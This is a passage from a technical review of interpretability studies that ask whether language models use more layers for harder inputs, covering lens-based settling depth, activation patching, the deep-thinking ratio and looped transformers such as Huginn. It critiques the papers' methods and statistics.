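| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28) | 17, 20, 18 | 25, 25, 25 | 26, 26, 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48) | 27, 30, 30 | 40, 40, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64) | 43, 46, 46 | 60, 57, 59 | 61, 59, 60 |

The choice of cut-off affects the measured effective depth much more than the task does. On HellaSwag, the effective depth of Qwen2.5-14B is 27, 40 or 45 layers depending on the cut-off, while changing the task moves each figure by at most three layers. The paper concludes that effective depth is largely the same for easy and hard tasks. It also found no increase in effective depth in the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which learned to write long chains of reasoning, and attributes their better results to longer output instead of deeper processing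 of each token.

The cosine column shows a hint of a difference. By this measure, AIME24 came later than HellaSwag in seven of the twelve models and at the same layer in five. But AIME24 came later than GSM8K in only three models and earlier in four, although its competition problems are far harder than GSM8K's school problems. The shift may therefore come from mathematical text rather than difficulty. By the overlap measure, AIME24 came later than HellaSwag in only one model and earlier in four.

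In the table, the distilled 1.5B model has an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K by the KL rule, compared with 20 and 24 on the other tasks. The value of 1 is clearly not a meaningful depth. A threshold at half the maximum can produce it if the curve dips briefly in an early layer. The paper describes its measures as somewhat unstable, especially the two based on the lens.

### Family stories with two to ten hops

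*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories about family relationships, in which the number of reasoning steps can be controlled. The stories come from a generator introduced in *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), which creates a random family tree, picks a relationship as the answer and works backwards to find $k$ facts that imply it. In a two-hop story ($k = 2$), Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model should continue with "daughter". All fourteen possible answers are single tokens, so the model can't write out any working first.

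The researchers generated 100 stories for each number of hops from two to ten. They tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters, and applied the logit lens at the last token.

In most of the smaller models, accuracy under the lens began to rise at the same layer for every number of hops. In the largest models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both accuracy and the total probability of all the family words rose several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

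That last result makes the cause less certain. The final sentence makes it clear that a family word comes next, so a model can predict that much without working out the relationship. If even this simpler prediction appears in later layers when the story is longer, something other than combining the relationships may be delaying it.

Family words generally became readable around two-thirds of the way up the model, but this happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. Curth and colleagues suggest that training affects how closely the residual stream matches the unembedding. The later readout in Qwen2.5 is therefore not evidence that it needs more steps to solve the story.

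The final layers can even hide a correct answer. On ten-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning was up to 50% accurate in its middle layers but only 10% accurate at the end, where its top token was often a fill-in-the-blank line. The researchers think this is partly because they did not use the model's chat format.

### Where the information moves

Curth and colleagues also used activation patching. They changed one relationship in a story so that the model's prediction changed, then restored the original state at one token and one layer. The logit difference is the original prediction's logit minus the new prediction's, and the recovery score is the share of the change in this difference that the restored state undoes, with negative values set to zero. If the difference is 3 in the original story, −2 in the changed story and 0.5 after patching, the patch undoes 2.5 of a change of 5, so the score is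 0.5. A high score at the changed word means either that the information hasn't yet reached later tokens or that attention will still move it from there to the last token, while a high score at the last token means the information has arrived.

In longer stories, the score at the changed word fell in earlier layers, and the score at the last token began to rise earlier. Curth and colleagues conclude that models generally use more layers to move information between tokens when the chain is longer.

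However, these stories contained only brothers and sisters before the change. A sibling's sibling is normally a sibling too, so the answer is "brother" or "sister" however long the chain is. After the researchers replace one relationship with a parent, the answer becomes "uncle" or "aunt", and the model only has to detect the exception. A ten-hop story is therefore longer than a five-hop one but requires hardly any more composition.

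A repeat of the experiment used stories that mixed all the relationships, so that more hops required more composition. Information again left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the last token earlier. Length alone could explain the earlier departure, because a longer story has more tokens that can read the changed word, and restoring the word's state in a later layer can't undo what they have already read.

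### Fine-tuning on the stories

The evidence for adaptive depth was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models that Curth and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 stories. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to selected matrices, here those in the attention sublayers.

After full fine-tuning, the correct answer appeared at later layers under the lens for stories with more hops, especially in the larger models. But these models did worse on stories with 11 to 15 hops, longer than any they had trained on, and lost their general language ability. GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 15.6 to over 1,000. With LoRA it rose only to 15.7, and the models continued to do well on the longer stories.

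The LoRA models solved short and long stories at similar depths according to the lens, but according to patching, longer chains made them start mixing information between tokens earlier and finish later. Both results can be correct, because the lens can't show an answer until the stream has a form that the unembedding can use, which in these models happens at about the same depth as before fine-tuning. A model might finish a two-hop story well before that layer and a ten-hop story just before it, and the lens would give the same depth for both.

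### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement, because results from Llama 3.1 8B support both sides. Its depth score stays flat as the number of hops increases on MQuAKE, but with the lens, answers to easy family stories appear at earlier layers than answers to hard ones.

The number of tokens averaged matters more. Curth and colleagues examined one token per story, while the other studies averaged over every token in an answer. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and five of them each need 20 more layers when the problem is hard. The average rises by only 5 × 20 / 200 = 0.5 layers. If the answer includes written working, most of its tokens may be easy to predict from the text before them, even when the problem is hard.

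The difficulty labels are also imprecise. HellaSwag and AIME24 differ in subject, vocabulary and format, and a competition problem may be hard because it takes an unusual idea rather than more dependent steps. The family stories at least have a defined number of relationships, although the all-sibling stories show that an extra relationship may not require another step of reasoning.

The studies also measure different kinds of depth. A depth score stays flat when the layers influencing later tokens stay in about the same place, while the answer appears later under the lens when the last token's state takes more layers to reach a readable form. A model could easily show both. Curth and colleagues also got mixed results for pretrained models when they measured the size and direction of each layer's write on their own stories, so better control over difficulty doesn't make all the measures agree.

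### Separating hops from prompt length

Every extra hop in the family stories adds a fact and normally a sentence, so a ten-hop story has about five times as many facts as a two-hop story. Curth and colleagues report no comparison at equal length. They chose the simplest version of the generator, without distracting facts, so that only the family relationships would make a story difficult. That choice also makes hop count and length rise together, much as task type and context length did in BERT.

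Length is an even bigger problem in a study of AI agents, which solve a task over several turns by calling tools and reading the results. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) adapted the layer-skipping experiment and found that as the turns went on, skipping a layer affected more of the later layers, and deeper ones. They attribute this to increasingly complex reasoning. But each turn adds to the context, and their measure takes the largest effect at any position in the text. A maximum over more positions tends to be higher even if the typical effect stays the same. They found the same pattern on other sets of tasks and with another model, but the context grew in those tests too.

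The story generator already offers a way to separate the two. Sinha and colleagues built in the option of adding facts that don't help answer the question, such as relatives of one of the people in the question who are not part of the chain. Three groups of stories would be enough for a basic test:

| Facts needed | Facts added | Total facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

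If readout depth differs between the first two rows, the difference would come from the added material. A difference between the last two rows, which are equally long, would be evidence that the number of hops affects readout depth. Both comparisons are necessary because length and hops could each explain part of the original difference.

Adding relatives to the two-hop stories, however, means the model has to work out which facts matter. This could push the answer to later layers and hide a real effect of the number of hops. Sentences about something unrelated, such as the weather, would add length but require less searching. Researchers could run both versions, and they would also need to match the number of tokens, the positions of the relevant facts and the correct answers. Final accuracy is harder to match. Keeping only the stories that a model gets right would make the groups more comparable,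 but the ten-hop stories that remain might be the ones with shortcuts.

The all-sibling stories could serve as another control. A chain of ten siblings and a chain of ten mixed relationships have the same number of hops and can be the same length, but only the mixed chain requires much composition. If the answer appeared equally late in both, the number of relationships to combine would be a poor explanation for the delay.

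## Settling depth as a measure of reasoning effort

The studies of difficulty start with questions known to be easy or hard and look for a difference in the layers. Other researchers work in the opposite direction, finding the layer at which a prediction settles and treating a late layer as a sign of greater effort. By 2026 this had been proposed as a measure of reasoning effort in language models, but the idea is older and comes from image recognition.

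### Prediction depth in image classifiers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, built a simple classifier at each layer of a trained network. It classifies an image by finding the 30 training images with the most similar internal states and picking their most common class. The prediction depth is the earliest layer where this classifier agrees with the network's final answer and still agrees at every later layer. For example, if the network's final answer is "cat" and the classifier gives "cat" at layer 3, "dog" at layer 4 and "cat" from layer 5 to the end, the prediction depth is 5.

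In three kinds of network, predictions for typical images settled early, some at the input, while those for confusing or mislabeled images settled near the end. The average settling depth was lowest for pictures of clothing and highest for a set with 100 object classes, which is probably how a person would rank the tasks by difficulty. Settling depths were also similar between networks trained from different random starts.

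Predictions that settled late were less often correct and less stable. When Baldock and colleagues trained up to 250 networks on different subsets of the images, the networks' predictions mostly matched on images where they settled early, and often differed on images where they settled late.

However, the same image can have different prediction depths in different networks. In another experiment, the researchers reduced the margin by which a network's top class wins, and the network then made its predictions only in the last layers. The images were the same, so late settling can come from the network rather than from the difficulty of the input.

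### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, apply a similar idea to language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They want a better measure of effort than the number of tokens, since longer reasoning is often worse. For every token the model writes, they apply the logit lens at each layer and compare the result with the final prediction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

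$$D_{t,l} = H\left(\frac{p_{t,L} + p_{t,l}}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,L}) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,l})$$

Here $p_{t,l}$ is the lens prediction for token $t$ at layer $l$, $L$ is the last layer and $H$ is entropy. The divergence is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. (This assumes logarithms to base 2. The paper doesn't name the base, but it tests a threshold of 0.75, and with natural logarithms the divergence can't exceed 0.69.)

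The settling depth $c_t$ is the first layer where the divergence is at most $g = 0.5$. A token counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers, and the deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[c_t \geq \lceil \rho L \rceil\right], \qquad \rho = 0.85$$

In the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B, the late range consists of layers 31 to 36.

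A divergence of 0.5 allows a large disagreement between the lens and the final output. If the final output gives one token all the probability, the lens reaches this threshold when it gives that token about 29%. Another token could still lead with 60%. A threshold of 0.25 would require about 58% for the final token, and a threshold of 0.75 would require only about 10%.

Chen and colleagues plotted one response layer by layer. Words like "and" and "is" settled fairly early, while numbers after "+" or "=" and the final answer settled late, as one would expect if late settling reflected calculation. The answer "13" began to show up in earlier layers once it had appeared in the text, since the model could then copy it instead of working it out. It is encouraging that copied and calculated tokens can settle at different depths, but this also means that repetition lowers the ratio.

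### First crossing or lasting agreement

The paper sets out to use a strict notion of settling, and for this it replaces the divergence with its running minimum, the lowest value reached so far:

$$\bar{D}_{t,l} = \min_{j \leq l} D_{t,j}$$

This step has no effect on the settling depth. The running minimum first falls to 0.5 at the same layer as the divergence itself, and afterwards it can't rise again, whatever the prediction does. An invented token in a ten-layer model shows the consequence:

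| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Running minimum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0 |

The formula gives a settling depth of 3. Yet the prediction moves away again at layer 4 and comes back for good only at layer 9, which is where the late range starts in a model with ten layers. The token therefore doesn't count as a deep-thinking token, although the model revised its prediction in late layers, and such revision is what the ratio is supposed to detect. A rule for lasting agreement would look at the later layers instead of the earlier ones:

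$$c_t^{\text{lasting}} = \min\left\{l : \max_{j \geq l} D_{t,j} \leq g\right\}$$

This gives layer 9. Prediction depth in image classifiers follows the same principle. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the two rules disagree on real tokens, so using the lasting rule might barely change their results or might change them a lot.

The paper's description of its two settings also contradicts its formulas in one place. It correctly says that raising $g$ lowers the ratio, because the lens prediction then counts as close enough sooner. But it also says that lowering $\rho$ lowers the ratio by narrowing the range of late layers, when the formula shows that this widens the range. In the 24-layer GPT-OSS-20B, the model used for this test, the late range is layers 23 and 24 for $\rho = 0.95$, and layers 20 to 24 for $\rho = 0.8$. A few lines later the paper calls high values of $\rho$ overly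 restrictive, which agrees with the formula. The mistake is probably in the text and not in the experiments, but anyone who reimplements the measure should follow the equations.

### A correlation over five points

To test the ratio, Chen and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at three reasoning levels, and two other reasoning models. They sampled 25 responses to every question in three mathematics competitions and in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In each of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, they sorted the responses by their ratio into five equal groups, calculated each group's accuracy, and correlated the two. They did the same with other measures:

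| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 |
| Shortness of the response | 0.594 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 |
| Average log-probability | 0.527 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 |

Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability. The deep-thinking ratio had a negative correlation in only two of the 32 settings, both on the 2024 AIME competition. The correlation was −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at the medium level and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

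These correlations are calculated from group averages, which remove most of the variation between single responses. If accuracy in the five groups were 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64%, at evenly spaced ratios, the correlation would be 1, but the ratio would be almost useless for judging a single response. With only five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and 12 of the 32 correlations do.

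The deep-thinking ratio's lead over self-certainty depends on two settings where self-certainty had a clearly negative correlation, DeepSeek-R1-70B on GPQA and GPT-OSS-20B at the low reasoning level on HMMT. In the other 30 settings, both measures have an average correlation of 0.68. Avoiding such failures is a real advantage, but the deep-thinking ratio also fails badly with Qwen3 on AIME 2024.

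The last two rows of the table give another reason for caution. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the negative average log-probability, so negative perplexity and log-probability rank responses identically and should produce the same five groups with the same accuracies. The correlations could still differ slightly because the relation between the two measures is nonlinear. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at the medium level on AIME 2025, the paper reports a correlation of 0.616 for one and −0.677 for the other. If differences in the samples or the calculation can reverse a correlation like this, a gap of 0.08 between two averages is hard to interpret.

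It is also unclear whether the researchers sorted the responses to each question separately or pooled all the questions. If they pooled them, the groups with a high ratio might simply contain more responses to easy questions, which would be the same problem as the mix of short and long examples in BERT.

The choice of distance matters even more than the choice of layers. With GPT-OSS-120B at the medium level, the correlation on AIME 2025 was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.633 with a distance based on cosine similarity, and −0.698 with the KL divergence. On HMMT the three values were 0.895, 0.172 and 0.409. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results with the KL divergence to its asymmetry and numerical instability. A simpler explanation is that they kept the threshold at 0.5, which is stricter for the KL divergence. When the final prediction is certain, a KL divergence of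 0.5 bits requires the lens to give the right token a probability of 71%, compared with 29% for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so far more tokens count as late. The correlation with the Jensen–Shannon divergence also weakened when they used a stricter threshold of 0.25. So the ratio may predict accuracy only if "settled" means rough agreement with the final prediction.

### Choosing among answers

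The deep-thinking ratio could be useful for picking good answers even if it doesn't measure effort. Chen and colleagues tested this use with a method called Think@n. The model starts 48 responses to a question. After 50 tokens, the method keeps the half with the highest deep-thinking ratios, lets the model finish those, and takes a majority vote. The table compares its accuracy with that of a vote over all 48 responses and a vote over the half with the highest self-certainty.

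| Model and benchmark | All 48 | Self-certainty | Think@n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
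| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8% | 68.2% | 69.7% |

Think@n is never less accurate than the full vote, and it needs about half as many tokens. It also compares responses to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the comparison. But the differences in accuracy are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 2 percentage points is less than one problem.

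The method saves compute by stopping half of the responses early, and any rule for choosing that half would save as much. The main results omit the obvious comparison, a vote over 24 responses picked at random, which uses the same compute and might do nearly as well as a vote over 48. The researchers also chose the distance and the two thresholds by looking at correlations on some of the same benchmarks, so a test on new questions with fixed settings would be more convincing.

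The early cut-off makes effort an unlikely explanation for the gains. A typical response to AIME 2025 had about 6,400 tokens. Selecting on the first 50, less than 1% of the response, gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 94.0% when selecting on whole responses and 92.0% to 92.7% with prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens. In the two sample responses in the paper, the opening tokens restate the geometry problem and propose coordinates. The ratios for these responses are 13.9% and 19.0%, which in a prefix of 50 tokens would be a difference of two or three tokens. The ratio may well reflect something about a promising start, but a response has hardly begun to solve the problem by that point.

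Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, use a related signal while a model is generating text. Their collapse depth is the first layer where the entropy of the logit lens prediction is at most 0.25 nats. If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.25 nats gives one of them a probability of about 93%. If no layer reaches the threshold, the token is assigned the depth of the last layer. They check only seven evenly spaced layers. $D(x)$ is the collapse depth as a fraction of the total depth, averaged over the response.

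This definition does not depend on the final prediction. If the lens concentrates its probability on the wrong token at layer 8, the entropy still collapses there. A token whose entropy stays high through the last layer counts as deep. When a model could begin its next sentence equally well with "So" or "Thus", the final entropy is at least 0.69 nats, and the token gets the greatest possible depth even though the choice is not difficult.

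Collapse depth by itself is a weak guide to correctness. Meng, Xie and Chen sampled 16 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. Accuracy rose from 17% among the responses with the lowest collapse depth to 41% among those with the highest. But across individual responses, the rank correlation between collapse depth and correctness was only about 0.15, and a randomly chosen correct response had a greater collapse depth than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 60% of the time. Choosing responses by collapse depth alone gave 63.2% accuracy, while choosing by likelihood gave 68.4%.

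The combination worked better than either signal. The method repeatedly rewrites a response from a random point onwards and decides whether to keep the new version, aiming for responses with a high value of

$$S(x) = 4\log p(x) + 5\,D(x)$$

Since $D(x)$ is at most 1, depth cannot outweigh a difference of more than 1.25 in log-likelihood, so it affects only close decisions. But the method makes up to 160 decisions per response, and a slight advantage can add up. Adding the depth term improved accuracy in all twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks, with a median gain of about 4 points. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 74.8% to 76.7%. This is decent evidence that the layers contain some information about quality that the likelihood doesn't capture, but even a weak association between depth and correctness, whatever its cause, could produce these gains.

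### Common words, copied words and split names

One possible cause is the kind of token in a response. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the layer at which the model's eventual prediction first becomes the top-ranked token. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, words such as "the" reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. The same pattern appeared when the researchers recorded the last time the prediction rose to the top rank instead of the first.

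A response full of formulas could therefore have a higher ratio than one that is mostly words, without any difference in effort per token. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of numbers and symbols settle late but only 10% of ordinary words do. A response that is half numbers and symbols would have a ratio of 25%, and one that is a fifth would have a ratio of 16%.

Part of the early settling of common words may come from the lens. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first for more than 75% of the texts, although such tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. If the lens shows "the" for most texts, it will be right early whenever the model really does write "the", just as a stopped clock is sometimes right. With the logit lens, by contrast, rare tokens dominated the early layers. Gupta and colleagues consider the logit lens unreliable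 there and checked the tuned lens for bias in two ways:

- The average probability that the lens gave to frequent tokens was about the same as in the model's final predictions. This is a weak check, since a lens that ignored the text and always showed the average prediction would pass it.
- They retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000. In the early layers of Pythia 6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top token. This makes a training bias less likely, at least for that word.

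The deep-thinking ratio uses the logit lens, so it doesn't have this early bias toward frequent tokens. But common words still settled early in the response that Chen and colleagues plotted.

A word's frequency could also affect its settling depth even if each layer does the same thing for common and rare words. Suppose every layer raises the correct token's logit by 1 relative to its strongest competitor. A common word that starts 2 behind catches up after two layers, while a rare word that starts 8 behind takes eight.

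Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that another apparent sign of extra processing for rare tokens was misleading. They gave five small Pythia models a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then sees "A B C" again and has to continue with "D". For each of four ranges of token frequency, they used an automatic method to find a circuit, a small set of connections between heads and MLPs that is enough for the task. Circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger and contained different connections, but a circuit found for one frequency range also worked for the others, and internal states were interchangeable between ranges. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the models compute anything different for rare tokens, though they didn't test for differences at single token positions and could have missed very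 small effects. A difference in settling depth between rare and common tokens needs the same kind of check before it counts as a difference in computation.

The share of late tokens also depends on how the tokenizer splits words. For facts whose answer has three tokens, such as "New York City", Gupta and colleagues found that the first token became the top-ranked prediction around layer 27 in Pythia 6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict. A tokenizer that kept the name whole would produce one late token and no early ones, raising the share.

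### Different models and topics

In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) measured the layer at which tokens settle in six open models. A token settles at the earliest layer from which the logit lens's top choice always matches the model's final one. The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in the base Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models.

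This result doesn't show that gpt-oss-20B uses more than twice as much reasoning effort as Llama, because the lens may decode one model's middle layers better than another's, and the models produced different text. Hu generated the text by always choosing the most probable token, without the models' chat formats, and many outputs ended up in loops. One run of 2,048 tokens from the Llama base model contained only 45 distinct tokens. A model that repeats the same phrase will probably settle early on most of its tokens.

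Settling depth also varied with topic within models. For the five models other than gpt-oss-20B, which has a different architecture, Hu calculated the share of parameters above the average settling layer. This share varied by a factor of up to 1.8 across prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films. Nine prompts are too few to separate the effect of topic from the effects of wording and repetition.

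Hu also found that entropy drops in the middle of the stack, before the top token becomes final, so the lens's distribution often concentrates on a few candidates before its top token stops changing. Collapse depth and settling depth therefore mark different events, and evidence that one of them predicts correctness is not evidence that the other does.

### Testing whether late settling means effort

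Late settling correlates with errors in image classifiers but with correct answers in the experiments on reasoning models. These findings don't necessarily conflict. A classifier's prediction may settle late because the image is hard, while among several responses to the same question, the one with more late-settling tokens may be the one where the model did more of the necessary work. But if "effort" can explain both a positive and a negative correlation with accuracy, neither correlation is good evidence that settling depth measures effort.

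The reasoning levels of GPT-OSS allow a more direct test because they change how much the model reasons without changing its weights. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, a higher level improved accuracy but lowered the deep-thinking ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens and needs less revision for each. They also warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or modes. Their explanation is plausible, but it would mean that the ratio measures the proportion of tokens that settle late rather than the total amount of effort.

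Their two sample responses to a geometry problem illustrate the difference. The incorrect response had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, or about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens. The correct one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, or about 710 deep-thinking tokens. If each deep-thinking token counts as one unit of effort, the model put more than five times as much effort into the wrong answer.

A better test would keep the token the same and vary how much calculation it requires. For example, prompts could have the model produce "13" by adding two numbers, by adding four, or by copying it from an earlier line. Frequency, word class and tokenization would then be identical. The prompts would need equal lengths, and the model should be about equally confident in its answer. Settling should be defined by lasting agreement and measured with more than one lens. If "13" still settled later with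 four numbers than with two, this would be evidence that settling depth increases with the amount of calculation.

Even then, the late layers might only be converting a finished answer into a form that the lens can read. Activation patching can help test this, and Gupta and colleagues used it on multiple-choice questions. According to the tuned lens, the model first moves the permitted options to the top ranks and chooses among them in later layers. The researchers copied the last token's state from a question about a text's sentiment into a question with the options A to D. Pythia 6.9B still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. The switch came at about the layer where the lens first showed all the options on top. In Llama 3 8B the two layers didn't match, because the lens also ranked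 "neutral" highly, which wasn't one of the options.

For the addition prompts, researchers could copy in the state after the equals sign from a sum with a different result. Suppose copying it at layer 18 or later makes the model give that other result, while the lens shows the result only from layer 30. By layer 18, the state would already contain everything the model needs from the rest of the prompt. The twelve layers in between might still be adding the numbers or just preparing the output. Researchers could distinguish these by copying the same state into a prompt that asks for the product instead of the sum. If the model then gives the product, the numbers were still separate at layer 18 and the later layers did the arithmetic. If it gives the sum, the addition was probably finished by then, and the late settling came from the output format.

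## Models that repeat the same layers

A depth-recurrent (or looped) transformer runs some of its layers several times, unlike the models discussed so far. The number of repeats can vary by input, so two questions of equal length can pass through different numbers of layers. Researchers can also set the number themselves.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced a model of this kind called Huginn. It has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers, or blocks. Two opening blocks, the prelude, process the text once. Four core blocks then run in a loop, and two closing blocks, the coda, turn the result into a prediction. For a text $x$ and $r$ passes through the core,

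$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

where $P$, $R$ and $C$ are the prelude, core and coda. The core starts from random noise, $s_0$, and receives the prelude's output $e$ again on every pass. With 32 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of passes varied randomly during training, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work with different numbers of passes.

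A position in this computation needs two coordinates, the block and the pass. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, combine them into one "virtual layer" number, $v = 2 + 4k + i$, for core block $i$ on pass $k$, with both counted from 0. This number gives the order of the steps, but it doesn't show that virtual layers 2, 6 and 10 are the same block. Relative depth becomes arbitrary, because the same state after eight passes is at 34/68, or 0.5, if the model will make 16 passes, and at 34/132, or 0.26, if it will make 32.

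### One state under two lenses

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden reasoning steps in Huginn. They asked it questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and used instructions and four examples to make it answer without writing out its working. With 16 passes, or 68 blocks in total, it got only 19% of the questions right.

They decoded the state $h$ after every block in two ways. One was the ordinary logit lens. The other, the coda lens, first runs the state through the model's own closing blocks:

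$$z_{\text{coda}} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(C(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))\big)\,W_U$$

The table shows the top five tokens for one question on the last pass, with the core blocks labelled R1 to R4.

| Block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
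| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The same pattern held over 100 questions. The logit lens showed many numbers after R1, R2 and R3 and almost none after R4, while the coda lens showed almost only numbers after R4 and almost none after R1 and R2. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4's output may have an unusual form because it has to work as input to both the next pass and the coda. The coda received only R4's output in training, so the coda lens's results for the other blocks may mean little.

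A plot of the answer's rank over all 68 blocks therefore zigzags with a period of four. The settling rules used for ordinary models would not work here, because under the logit lens R4's output hardly ever agrees with the final prediction, even on the last pass. A rule that requires lasting agreement would place nearly every token's settling depth in the coda.

The zigzag can continue after the computation has finished. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that if a loop reaches a fixed point, a state that another full pass leaves unchanged, then the output of each block in the loop also stays the same from pass to pass. These outputs can differ between blocks. Suppose block A adds 3 to a number and block B halves the result. Starting from 0, the outputs are 3, 1.5, 4.5, 2.25, 5.25 and 2.625. With more passes, the output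 of A approaches 6 and the output of B approaches 3, so the sequence keeps alternating between values close to 6 and 3.

Blayney and colleagues found such cycles in Huginn and two other looped models. A fourth model, Ouro, normally runs its whole stack four times, and it kept drifting when they ran it for longer. Within the usual four passes, though, each pass resembled a run through an entire ordinary model, with its own "early" and "late" layers. The logit lens became more accurate towards the end of a pass, lost accuracy at the start of the next and then recovered.

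### Looking for an intermediate result

To avoid the zigzag, Lu and colleagues followed one block per lens, R3 for the logit lens and R4 for the coda lens. They chose 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 6 and 7 for 2 × 3 + 1. In this example, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7 if the model first calculates 6 and then uses it to get 7.

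Instead, both digits rose quickly in the first few passes, and the final answer generally ranked higher. The researchers found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, though they don't rule it out. In most examples, the two digits swapped ranks around the sixth pass. The researchers speculate that the model may be re-evaluating its answer.

The test has trouble detecting either outcome. Digits could rise together simply because the model predicts that the answer is a digit. A digit unrelated to the calculation would control for this, but the comparison token was the word "the". The four examples in the prompt had the answers 7, 6, 7 and 5, which could have raised those digits in particular. As with ordinary models, a result can also be present in a form that neither lens decodes.

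Using the Jacobian lens, Wang and Reid also found that in Huginn, a lens built to predict the effect on a given pass worked reliably only for the one or two passes before it. With a prompt about the capital of "the country famous for sushi", a lens aimed at the end of the model ranked "Tokyo" first on passes 14 and 15. A lens aimed at pass 4 ranked it first on passes 2 and 3, so a researcher using only the first lens would have concluded that the answer appeared about twelve passes later than it did.

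The same effect can give a false impression of progress. When Wang and Reid used lenses aimed at four of the 16 passes, concepts related to the answer seemed to accumulate as the loop went on. With a lens for every pass, the number of these concepts rose over the first few passes, stayed roughly level through the middle of the loop and jumped only in the coda.

Wang and Reid also replaced the core's input, from a chosen pass onwards, with the input from a prompt that differed in one word. In all 30 tests, Huginn gave the new prompt's answer, even when the swap came at pass 12 of 16. The new answer took only about four passes to become the top-ranked one. For these prompts, the answer therefore did not depend on most of the earlier passes, and the nominal 68 layers greatly overstate the number of sequential steps behind it. But the tests used only three pairs of prompts, and a harder question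 might need results from earlier passes.

### When a token stops changing

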